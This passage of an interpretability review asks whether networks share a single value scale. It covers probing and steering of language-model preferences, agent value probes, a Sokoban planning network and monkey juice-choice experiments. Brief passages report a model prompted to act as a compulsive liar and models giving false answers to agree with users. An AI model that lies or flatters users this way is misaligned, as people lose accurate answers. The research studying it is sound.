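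Gilg and colleagues' probe also distinguishes true statements from false ones, although they trained it only on choices between tasks. On Gemma, true statements scored 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones. When the prompt told the model to be a compulsive liar, false statements scored 1.84 standard deviations higher. The probe may be reading what the current persona wants to say. But the text encoder's readings also reversed when a prompt told the model to lie, so the wording of the prompt could explain some of the reversal.

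Together, the two studies make it plausible that value and assent share part of a direction, but they don't show that a model weighs value against assent. To test for common units, a task would have to make the model give up something good for something true, and none of Lu and colleagues' tasks did.

### What partial transfer means

Suppose a probe trained on type A options predicts the scores of type B options with a correlation of 0.71. The network might have one scale that the probe reads with some noise, or each type B score might be the sum of two uncorrelated, equally variable parts, one in a code shared with type A and one in a code that only type B uses. In the second case, a probe that read the shared part perfectly would have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the total score.

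The network's choices can help distinguish these possibilities. A researcher can train a second probe on the part of type B options' scores that the first probe misses. If the second probe's readings help predict choices between two type B options, but not choices between a type B option and an option of another type, that part of the score stays outside the shared scale. If the readings help equally in both cases, the network probably adds the two parts before comparing options. It then has a shared scale, but the first probe found only part of it.

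Research on truth shows that a network can have both general and specific directions for the same concept. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a probe on each of five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, including facts about the world, logic and fiction. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, but did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) when the model gave a false answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the data worked in every case.

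Failure to transfer from one type to another therefore doesn't rule out a shared direction. But success after training on all types is weaker evidence for one than successful transfer is, because a probe can combine separate codes in its weights. The model also may not use a direction that covers every type. When Ying and colleagues steered a model, directions specific to one kind of truth made it more confident in correct answers, while the general direction slightly worsened its performance.

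The result can also depend on which layer is probed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on simple factual statements was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, it got almost every answer backward in layers 4 to 10, then worked well in the middle layers. A researcher who tested only layer 6 would have concluded that the network encodes truth in opposite ways for the two kinds of statement.

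Gilg and colleagues found a similar mixture for preferences. They removed their probe's direction from Gemma's recorded activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe predicted utilities almost as well as the original on the training topics, but far less well on unseen topics. Gemma thus seems to have one direction that generalizes across topics and several others that predict preferences only within the training topics.

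Gilg and colleagues also removed the general direction while Gemma was choosing. Its most frequent choice stayed the same in 98% to 99% of pairs, even when they removed the direction at layer 23, where steering worked best. When they removed a random direction instead, the most frequent choice stayed the same in 75% to 96% of pairs. They think the model spreads the computation over many directions, some of which the random ones happened to disrupt. Steering along the general direction can change Gemma's choices, but those choices don't depend on that direction alone.

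## Intervening on the value representation

Steering along a preference direction controlled nearly all of Gemma's choices between tasks, but removing the same direction changed almost none of them. These results are compatible because steering tests whether the direction can change choices, while removal tests whether choices depend on it.

### Necessary, sufficient and specific

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a part of a network as *necessary* for a behavior if the behavior disappears when we remove the part, and *sufficient* if the behavior occurs when only that part is active. The survey tests necessity by ablation, and sufficiency by activation patching into a run whose input lacks the relevant information.

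Suppose a network picks a mathematics task with a score of 3 over a fiction task with a score of 2. If the scores are necessary for this choice, erasing both should remove the network's preference for the mathematics task. If changing a score is enough to change the choice, raising the fiction task's score to 4 should make the network pick that task without any change to the prompt.

A network can pass one test and fail the other. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that several pathways may each be able to produce a behavior, so no single one is necessary. They call a direction that steers behavior a "control handle". Such a direction may mix several concepts or work by a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) also warns that a successful intervention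 doesn't necessarily reveal how the unmodified network computes its answer.

The intervention also has to affect value specifically. Zeroing Xu and colleagues' value neurons ruined a model's mathematics, but it might have ruined any long piece of writing. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty when electrically stimulating a brain region changes an animal's choices, because the stimulation may have affected something other than value.

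### Doses, controls and damage

A single strong intervention can change a choice for many reasons, so researchers vary its strength and direction. If a network compares scores, stronger steering should shift the choice further, and steering in the opposite direction should shift it the other way. Damage to the network's processing often produces a different pattern. For example, strong steering in either direction along Jiang and colleagues' value axis made a model less likely to pick the steered option.

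The usual control is a random direction of equal size. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) found that this control can be too weak. The study tested whether language models use the real cause of an answer when they explain it. A sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option made three models pick that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that predicted the named option with an R² of 0.95. Intervening on this direction affected the explanation more than intervening on a matched random direction. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of the effect had little to do with which option the sentence named.

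Eftekharizadeh recommends subtracting the effect of such a control from the effect of the real intervention, and choosing the layer before seeing any steering results. Researchers should also measure how much each edit changes the activations, because removing a direction subtracts the activations' component along it, which may be large for one direction and small for another. A failed test shows only that the claim is "not established", because the network might use a different layer or direction.

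To control for general damage, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares steering directions at strengths that cause equal changes in a model's next-word predictions after unrelated sentences. Matching strengths this way doesn't guarantee equal damage on the task itself, so a researcher should also check the abilities a choice depends on, such as remembering the options and naming a legal one.

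### A prediction for three options

Many networks turn scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose options A, B and C have scores of 1, 0 and 0.5, and an experimenter raises B's score by 0.5.

| | A | B | C | Ratio of A to C | Ratio of B to A | Ratio of B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
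| After | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.65 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

B's probability rises, and the probabilities of A and C shrink by the same factor, so the ratio of A to C doesn't change. The ratios of B to A and B to C each grow by a factor of 1.65.

A network with a separate rule for each pairing need not behave this way, since an edit might strengthen B against A without changing how B compares with C. However, any edit that changes only B's final output number will produce the pattern in the table, even in a network of separate heuristics. The test is therefore most informative if the three options belong to different types and the experimenter intervenes before the final layer, using a direction learned from a fourth type.

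Some selection rules break the prediction even though the scores share a scale:

- If the network always takes the highest score, it picks A every time until B's score passes 1.
- If the scores have bell-curve noise, as in the Thurstonian model, the ratio of A to C changes slightly. With a variance of 0.5 for each score, it rises from about 2.3 to 2.4.
- If the network divides each score by the total of all three before the softmax, raising B narrows the gap between A and C. Their ratio falls from 1.40 to 1.28.

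Raising one option's value might take probability only from options of the same type, which would also count against a shared scale. Suppose A is a mathematics task, B and C are fiction tasks, and the network first picks a type, with equal probability, and then a task within that type. Raising B's value then leaves A's probability at 0.50 and lowers C's from 0.31 to 0.25.

A constant ratio doesn't rule out a cutoff, either. If a network rejects any option below 0.4 and applies a softmax to the rest, the ratio of A to C is 1.65 both before and after the push. A series of smaller pushes would reveal the cutoff, because B's probability jumps from 0 to about 0.25 when its score reaches 0.4.

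Adding an option to a menu is like raising its score from a very low value, so the odds between the other two should again stay the same. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested this on models that sort short texts into categories. An extra category typically changed the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival by only 1% to 3% in a model that scored each category separately, but by a factor of two to three in a language model that read all the categories in its prompt. A steering experiment on a language model should therefore keep the menu fixed.

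The commercial model that Rajput and colleagues mainly studied fell between these two. When they added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the right answer's probability dropped only from 65.6% to 64.0%. It would have dropped to about 49% if the ratio had stayed constant. The paraphrase mostly took probability from the answer it resembled, as in the example where the network picks a type first. *DeepHalo* (2026) describes such effects by splitting an option's utility into a part that depends only on that option and corrections for the other options available. The ratio is constant if all the corrections are zero.

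### Agents that pick worse actions than a probe

Luo and colleagues tested whether language models act on the action values in their activations. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B as agents in two environments. In Grid, the agent crosses a five-by-five map to reach a goal. It sees only the four adjacent cells, but each prompt lists everything it has seen so far. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the agent searches and clicks until it buys something, and its reward depends on how well the product matches the instructions. The agents often repeated actions without making progress. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on 12.6% of maps and alternated between the same two moves at some point in 81.2% of its runs.

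In Grid, the researchers defined a move's value by the length of the shortest path remaining after it, treating unseen cells as free. In WebShop, they let the model continue 40 times after each candidate click and averaged the rewards. They then trained linear probes to rank the actions from activations recorded before the model answered. The table shows how often the probe and the model picked the better action.

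| Environment and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

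The Grid probes were right in at least 97.9% of states, while the models were right in 41% to 64%. In WebShop, the probes were right more than 80% of the time and the models about half the time.

Luo and colleagues then tried to make the models' preferences follow the probes' readings. They first steered the models along each probe's direction, by the amount that should produce the desired change in its reading, but this had little effect on the preferences.

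Their second method, Natural Value Transport, learns how the activations change when values change. For Grid, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that one cell was blocked in the first and free in the second. They recorded the change in activations, Δh, and the change in the four values that the probe read, Δv. They then fitted a matrix M so that

Δh ≈ M Δv

To make the agent prefer going up to going right, they multiplied M by the desired change in values and added the result to the activations. For WebShop, they fitted the same formula to the differences between two products on a page.

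These edits shifted the models' preferences more consistently, mainly in late layers. Their size alone doesn't explain the difference, because edits of the same size along the probe direction worked at some layers but followed no consistent pattern across the two environments. Random edits and edits from a shuffled version of the method also did not consistently reproduce the late-layer effect.

When the researchers steered the agents throughout each run, using the probe to choose the preferred action, the results improved for every model:

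| Model | Grid success | WebShop reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% to 30% | 0.473 to 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% to 64% | 0.417 to 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% to 68% | 0.358 to 0.452 |

The Grid figures come from 100 maps, so the gain of six maps for GPT-OSS-20B could be chance. The table compares steered runs only with unsteered ones, so it doesn't show how much a random push would have helped agents that were stuck in loops. Steering did little general damage in WebShop, where the share of invalid actions rose by at most one percentage point and fell for Qwen2.5-32B. In Grid, a program replaced moves into known obstacles with legal ones, so the low rate of invalid actions there is weaker evidence that steering did little damage.

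The Grid edits may also alter more than value information, as the researchers acknowledge, because they learned the edits from prompts in which a cell was blocked or free. An edit that made the cell on the right look blocked would turn the agent away from it without any comparison of values. Checking whether the edits also change the output of a probe for obstacles would help distinguish this explanation from a change in value.

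Even if the edits change only value, the experiments don't test whether a network uses one scale for options of different types, because they compare moves with moves and products with products.

### Why reading and writing directions differ

A probe's direction can predict value very well and still be a poor direction for changing it. Suppose a network has two activations. Each unit of value raises the first by 1 and leaves the second alone. Each unit of prompt length raises the first by 3 and the second by 1. The best probe has weights of 1 and −3, because the length then cancels out:

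(value + 3 × length) − 3 × length = value

But when the value changes, only the first activation moves. If the next layer takes the first activation as its input, a push of size 1 along that activation raises the input by 1. An equal push along the probe's weights raises it by only 0.32 and mostly lowers the second activation. The probe's direction would work better only if the next layer canceled out the length the way the probe does.

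Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two extremes in three language models, using the formula

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations for two classes, such as true and false answers, Σ describes how the activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction like the probe's in the example, and a very large λ gives the direction of Δμ.

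The best probes predicted both truthfulness and sentiment with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference. In all three models, the directions that steered best were closer to the plain difference. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the models' answers 21% to 64% as much as the plain difference did, with equal side effects. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the plain difference, but directions between the two did better. Neither concept is the value of an option, but the result fits Luo and colleagues' finding, because their more effective edits also come from how the activations change.

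The best layer for probing can also differ from the best layer for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a probe was most accurate at layer 27, but steering was strongest at layer 20. This may be because the information is clearest in a late layer, when few layers remain to use it.

Choosing a better direction doesn't always help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports seven attempts to turn a signal that predicts correct answers into a direction that produces them. The attempts used the probe's weights, the difference between averages, and several trained methods. None consistently raised success on new questions, although the tests were small.

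### When the probe does the calculation

Luo and colleagues conclude that the agents represented the right values but failed to use them. But in Grid, the probe learned from an outside standard, the shortest path, so it may have calculated the values itself. Suppose the activations contain the agent's column, 2, and the goal's column, 5. A linear probe can subtract the first from the second and get 3, a positive number that favors moving right, even if the network never did this subtraction.

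The activations in Grid contain much of the information such a calculation needs. Another linear probe recovered the whole known map without a mistake in 72% to 80% of states. Luo and colleagues compared their value probe with a simple rule that ignores obstacles, and the probe still ranked moves correctly when an obstacle forced a detour. This is evidence that the probe does more than subtract coordinates. But the map is small, and the probe could combine the coordinates with simple features such as "the cell on the right is blocked". A probe trained directly on the map would be a better comparison than the simple rule.

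This objection applies less to WebShop, because the values there come from what happened when the model itself continued from each click. The probe could still be detecting how well a product's description matches the instructions, and the model might represent that match without valuing it.

In a grid with four rooms, Okcu and colleagues fitted the same kind of value model to the same activations twice, using different labels. The model predicted 45.4% of held-out actions when the labels were the agent's own actions, and 96.0% when they were an optimal planner's actions. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a cleaner ranking of the actions than the agent's behavior reflects. But the result is equally consistent with the objection that activations describing the state in enough detail let a model learn the planner's ranking whether or not the network computes it.

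One way to decide would be to use a planner that heads for a cell other than the goal. The agent has no reason to value getting closer to that cell. If a probe predicts this planner's actions just as well, the probe's success with the real goal is little evidence that the network computes value.

Steering along the probe's direction can't show whether the network represents value or the probe calculates it. Luo and colleagues found that this steering had little effect. We would expect that result if the probe calculates the value, but also if the network represents value and the direction used to read it differs from the direction needed to change it.

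### The gap between belief and action

Okcu and colleagues also measured how well an agent's actions fit its beliefs and values. They analyzed 3,194 of GPT-OSS-20B's decisions in the maze with the key and the locked door, a nine-by-nine grid that the agent sees in full. For each decision, they compared the model's move without reasoning with its move after reasoning.

They estimated the agent's belief with probes that assign a probability to each possible state s, meaning a position together with whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open. For the agent's values, they used the state values g described earlier, fitted to its own moves. T(s,a) is the state that action a leads to, and E is the average over the states in the belief. The *belief–action gap* for the chosen action a is

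R = max E[g(T(s,a′))] − E[g(T(s,a))]

where the maximum is over all actions a′. R is the expected value lost by not taking the best action under the belief. A second quantity, I, is what the agent would gain on average by learning its true state before choosing.

In an example the researchers constructed, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, although moving up has an expected value of 3.95. An agent that knew its state could expect 5.34. R is therefore 3.95 − 2.47 = 1.48, and I is 5.34 − 3.95 = 1.39.

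| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the agent's actions fitted its estimated beliefs and values better, although the beliefs had become less precise. On held-out states, the position probe identified the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. The better actions therefore don't seem to come from more precise beliefs about the agent's position.

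But R depends on how well the researchers estimate the agent's values. If the estimates are poor, there will be a gap even when the agent acts perfectly on its real values. The fitted values predicted the agent's moves poorly before it reasoned and better afterward, so part of the fall in R may come from a better fit.

More direct evidence comes from three decisions in which the agent tried to walk into a wall. When the researchers asked the model separately about the same grid, it correctly said the direction was blocked. But the question may have prompted the model to work out something it had not considered when it moved.

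To find out what controls the action, Okcu and colleagues edited the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far. Adding a direction associated with an action made the model choose that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction of equal size. Replacing all of these activations at one layer with those from another decision made the model choose the other decision's action in 20.8% of cases.

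Changing the words worked much better. The researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model switched to that move every time when it had assigned a probability below 0.7 to the action it eventually took, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed its preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

One likely reason for the difference is that the agent still had the rest of the prompt and reasoning after each edit to the activations. The steering direction also represented an action, not a value, so its failure is little evidence about whether the agent compares values. The researchers say only that the edits they tried did not reliably control the action.

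### A hidden state attached to a neutral label

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser gave an option a value it didn't have before. They built their steering direction from the difference between a model's average activations on passages about good states, such as relief, and on passages about bad ones, such as dread. They also removed patterns common in neutral text.

Each model wrote six short passages about each of the two meaningless zones. In the version where it wrote them without steering, the researchers then reran it on the finished conversation and steered it only during the turns about one zone. A transformer stores intermediate results for each token it processes and can use them when processing later tokens. When the model chose a zone with the steering off, the steering had changed only these stored results.

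In one session with OLMo-2-32B, positive steering raised the odds of the steered zone from about 6 to 1 to about 34 to 1. Across sessions, choices shifted with the strength and sign of the steering in five of the seven models. Berg and Kaiser also ran several of the controls that such a claim needs:

- *Random directions.* They tested 24 random directions of equal size, and in OLMo-2-32B these had much smaller effects, centered near zero.
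- *Other concepts.* Directions for indoor or outdoor, large or small, and fast or slow had smaller effects than valence in the five models. Some of them shifted the choice the same way with either sign, as if the model slightly disliked any steering.
- *Salience.* When the question was which zone to avoid, the effect reversed in all five models. This counts against salience as the explanation.
- *Damage.* Most models could still repeat the passages about as accurately as before. Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Small-24B became less accurate at higher strengths.

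The average effect across the two questions, with the sign reversed for "avoid", was larger than for any random direction in all seven models. In Qwen3-32B, the effect came entirely from the question about which zone to avoid. But the pushes were large. At full strength they were 15% to 70% of the activations' typical size, depending on the model, compared with 6% for the strongest steering that Gilg and colleagues report.

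The value seems to attach to the zone itself. The researchers rewrote the passages so that a person called Maya visited the zones and steered the model during her visits. The model's choice shifted about as much as when the passages described its own visits. In a related experiment, its predictions about a third person who had never visited either zone shifted at least as much as its own choices.

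The experiment is good evidence that a value-related change in a model's activations is enough to change its choice. It doesn't show that this direction is necessary for ordinary choices. Because both options were zones, it also doesn't show that models compare different types of options on one scale. Adding a third zone that is never steered would test the prediction about ratios. Replacing one zone with a mathematics task, and then with a fiction task of equal utility, would test whether the same amount of steering has the same effect against both.

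Berg and Kaiser also compared OLMo-2-32B at four stages of its training. The valence direction hardly changed after the first stage, in which the model learned only to predict text. But at that stage, steering along the direction had little effect on the model's later choices. Most of the effect appeared when the developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so the model represented valence before its choices depended much on it.

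## Tracing the score to the choice in a Sokoban network

Steering can show that a score affects a choice, but not the steps by which one option beats another inside the network. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found one such step in the weights of a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

Finding the selection step in the weights is stronger evidence than successful steering, because steering can change a choice by a route the network doesn't normally use. The weights stay the same for every input, so if a negative weight connects one option's activation to another's, a strong first option will tend to weaken the second in any position. Researchers can test this by removing the weight. If the options compete through it, both should then stay active. The studies of chess networks found parallel pathways for different moves,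 but no point before the final output where the moves compete.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid and onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained the network on levels with four boxes and four targets. It earned 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and it lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

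The design comes from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). "Model-free" means the network has no built-in model of what its moves will do, and no search program. It has 1.29 million parameters and three recurrent layers, which carry activations from one step to the next. The layers run three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, each a grid with one activation for every square of the board. Small sets of weights called *kernels* compute a square's new activations from those of the squares around it, and the same kernels apply everywhere on the board.

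After two billion steps of training, the network solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a harder set. It solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move. It also tends to walk in circles early in a level without touching a box, and about 75% of these circles disappeared when the researchers gave it six idle steps at the start. Both findings suggest that it is planning.

### Plans that a probe can read

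Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan in a network of the same design. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the routes grew forward from a box and backward from a target. In others, the network started on a short route that was blocked and then switched to a longer one. Bush and colleagues took this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans, but their evidence consisted of selected examples.

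The researchers also built 200 levels with a short and a long route for a box, and another 200 with the same choice for the agent. They then tried to make the network take the long route by adding the probes' directions to its activations. For box routes, this worked in 56% to 81% of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with 4% to 32% for randomly generated probes. For agent routes, it worked in 90% to 99%, compared with 28% to 34%.

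Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also found that editing the plan changed the network's moves. But they could not find a separate value for each competing plan and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by comparing the values of plans. The later work on the weights suggests how the network can select a plan without such values.

### From a path to a move

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that most have a recognizable meaning. The last column of the table shows how often changing a group's activations made the agent choose a different move.

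| Channels | Number | What they represent | Agent redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave a square | 53.2% |
| Combined paths | 29 | Planned moves in two or more directions | — |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 4 | The agent's next move | 98.9% |
| Next move, across the board | 4 | The same move, copied to every square | 99.7% |
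| Objects | 8 | Mostly the locations of targets | — |
| Unlabeled | 21 | No clear pattern | — |

The first three groups are the *path channels*. If a box should go down twice and then right, the "down" channels are active on the first two squares of its path and the "right" channels on the next ones.

Some kernels start a path by activating the squares next to boxes and targets. Other kernels extend the path one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. The kernels that extend it in a straight line have larger weights than those that turn it, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

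When a path runs into a wall, the activation there becomes negative. The extension kernels carry negative activations as well as positive ones, so the negative value spreads back along the path and erases its last few squares. Another path can then grow in its place.

If two paths would push the same box in different directions, the channels for those directions compete. Each one strengthens itself and weakens the others on the same square. Suppose "down" has a strength of 0.6 and "right" has 0.5. At every update, each strength becomes 1.5 times its old value minus the other's old value, within limits of 0 and 1. (These numbers are invented, and the real network's updates are more complicated.)

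| Update | Down | Right | Down, without the connection | Right, without the connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A small initial lead is enough for "down" to eliminate "right". Without the connection between them, both directions remain, and the network doesn't settle on one.

Only channels for roughly the next ten steps compete this way. Separate long-term channels hold later moves, so the network can plan for one box to cross a square going down and another to cross it later going right.

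The agent-movement channels copy the winning path, shifted to the square the agent has to push from. They also compute how the agent can walk to the box. The next-move channels select the move planned for the agent's current square and copy it across the board, where the output module reads it.

### How well the evidence supports the mechanism

To test whether the path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step but let them recompute their activations. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did this to the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels than other channels, they also tested a random 37 of the path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%. This is good evidence that the path channels hold most of the long-term plan. The experiment reveals little about how the network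 selects a plan, because erasing the plan would lower the solve rate however it was chosen.

The 86.3% figure for the box-movement channels comes from a lenient measure. For each position, the researchers tried to redirect the agent to other moves and counted a success if any attempt worked. In the 2024 study, the box probe redirected the agent in 82.5% of cases by the lenient measure, but in only 49.3% when each direction counted separately. Some of the failures were pushes that would have trapped a box, which may be why the redirection failed.

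The most direct evidence for competition comes from a level with two equally good paths, one starting down and the other right. Both were about equally active at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both paths stayed active, as expected if the paths compete through those kernels.

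They tested pruning on a larger scale, using positions from 512 levels in which a planned move lost more than half its strength right after the activation at a neighboring square turned negative. When they made that activation positive, the planned move no longer weakened in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. Short-term channels also become negative when they lose a competition, which makes the lower figure less surprising.

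The account of path extension also helped the researchers repair a failure. The network trained on 10-by-10 boards and can't solve long zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15, where its paths fade before they connect. Multiplying by 1.2 the weights that maintain and extend these paths let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25.

Four more networks, trained separately, developed similar path channels and extension kernels. Most of the networks also had the weight pattern that produces competition. All the networks had the same design, so a transformer might solve Sokoban differently.

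### Is the strength of a path its value?

The first version of the paper compared the activations to a value function because their strength determines when the network abandons a path and which path it keeps. It presented the network as an example of a learned optimizer with its own value function. It also noted that, unlike in ordinary search, the network considers each box separately and each layer has its own plan and values.

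Taufeeque and colleagues published a revised version in 2026, and in its abstract they write about plans rather than a value function. In the discussion, they still compare the activations to action values, and in the slides for a talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they say they can identify "sort of a value function". The main experiment on competition is the same, so the change is mostly in emphasis.

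The activations can reasonably be called a plan. A strong activation predicts where a box will go, but that doesn't make it a value, since a high probability in a policy predicts the same thing without being a value. Once the competition between paths is over, the winner's activation is strong and the loser's is weak even if the two were nearly equal at first, so the activations then record a decision. If they ever represent how good the paths are, they must do so earlier, while several paths are still active.

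The negative activations support the value reading. Unlike the probabilities in a policy, path activations could show that every option is bad, because all the directions from a square can be negative at once. But a negative activation might also just mark a path as blocked, without measuring how bad it is.

If strength measured expected reward, the network should prefer the shorter of two paths that both work, because each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with one path of 13 squares and another of 7. They set the network's initial activations so that each path was already built except for two squares. The longer path's activation was stronger on arrival, and the network settled on that path, although its six extra pushes would lower the reward by 0.6. When they left three squares missing from the longer path and two from the shorter, the network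 settled on the shorter one.

Strength therefore depends on how soon a path connects, at least in this level. Shorter paths tend to connect first, because each application of a kernel extends a path by only one square. The preference for straight paths also has some basis in reward, because the agent must walk around to another side of a box before it can push the box in a new direction. The network seems to have learned a process that usually favors paths requiring fewer moves, without calculating how many moves each path requires.

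The network does have an explicit estimate of state value, because it was trained with a value head. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to predict this estimate from the activations of the whole board, with an R² of 97.7% to 99.7%. They think the probe was probably counting the squares the agent planned to step on. The length of the plan almost completely determines the value. For example, if no box is on a target yet and the plan takes 30 steps, the remaining reward is 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points, ignoring the discount for later rewards. If they are right about the probe, the network would be deriving the value from a plan it had already formed, rather than using values to select the plan as a value-first chooser does.

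Probes that read one square at a time predicted the value head's output less well, with an R² of 41.0% to 79.2%. The researchers checked by eye whether these probes gave different values to different plans and found no such pattern.

### One square or the whole board

An evaluation function doesn't have to agree with the training reward, so the strength of a path can still serve as a score for each direction a box could take out of a square. The scores for "down" and "right" must be comparable, because the stronger one suppresses the other. None of the chess studies established this much, and the evidence here comes from the network's weights as well as from interventions.

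A shared scale also requires comparisons between other kinds of options, such as pushing one box or pushing another. The same kernels build paths at every square, which is some reason to expect the boxes' scores to have common units. But common units matter only if the network compares those scores, and the competition that Taufeeque and colleagues found takes place within a single square. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, apparently to save steps. The researchers say they can't yet explain how it decides when to switch.

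In one level from the 2024 study, the network kept trying to push two boxes onto the same target. We would expect mistakes like this if it planned for each box separately, but one level is weak evidence.

To test whether the network compares boxes, a researcher could use a level where two boxes are equally far from the agent and have equally easy paths. The researcher would strengthen one box's path in small steps and check whether the agent switches to pushing that box first. If the network compares the boxes' paths by strength, the agent should switch when the two strengths are about equal. If strength only selects a route for each box, the order should not change.

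Even a positive result would cover a narrow range of options, because every box earns the same reward on every target. Playing well depends mostly on whether a plan works and how many steps it takes. A harder test would be to train a network on levels with more targets than boxes, where some targets are worth 3 points and others 1. With a penalty of 0.1 per step and no discounting, a 3-point target is worth up to 20 extra steps. If the network switches to a nearer 1-point target when the 3-point target is about 20 steps farther away, and the strengths of the two paths cross at the same point, strength would be tracking a combination of reward and step penalty.

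## Value neurons in monkeys

Neuroscientists have searched for a shared scale in monkeys for more than two decades, often by offering them a choice of juices. The researchers inferred the value of each option from the monkeys' choices, found neurons whose activity varied with those values, changed the options on offer, and finally stimulated the neurons electrically. These experiments cover most of the tests described so far, mainly in one brain region, the orbitofrontal cortex.

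In a typical trial, a monkey sees two sets of colored squares on a screen. The color shows the type of juice, and the number of squares shows the amount. The monkey moves its eyes to one set and receives the juice it represents. Each juice is a type of option, so the question is whether neurons score all the juices in the same units.

### Exchange rates between juices

Suppose a monkey prefers juice A to juice B when the amounts are equal. The experimenter offers more and more of B until the monkey picks each juice half the time. Shi (2021), in *Causal Function and Bias Correlation of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in Economic Choices*, fits such choices with a formula that, leaving out a term for the order of the offers, is

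P(B over A) = Φ(a₀ + a₁ ln(q_B/q_A))

Here q_A and q_B are the amounts, and Φ is the bell-curve function from the Thurstonian model. The monkey is indifferent when the expression in brackets is zero, which happens when q_B/q_A equals e^(−a₀/a₁). This ratio is the exchange rate. If a₀ is −2.77 and a₁ is 4, one drop of A is worth two drops of B, and the formula predicts these choices:

| Offer | Chance of choosing B |
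|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 1 of B | 0.3% |
| 1 drop of A or 2 of B | 50% |
| 1 drop of A or 3 of B | 95% |
| 3 drops of A or 5 of B | 23% |

In the last row, the A option is worth six drops of B, so the monkey usually prefers it to five.

Adding a third juice makes it possible to check whether a monkey's choices fit a single scale. If one drop of A is worth two of B, and one drop of B is worth 1.5 of C, then one drop of A should be worth three of C. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad tested monkeys on three juices in 2008 and found that the exchange rates did multiply in this way. As with language models, coherent choices are not enough to show that the values share an internal scale, so the researchers also recorded from neurons.

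### Three groups of neurons

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe the groups of neurons that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found in 2006:

- *Offer value cells* follow the value of one particular juice on offer, whether or not the monkey picks it.
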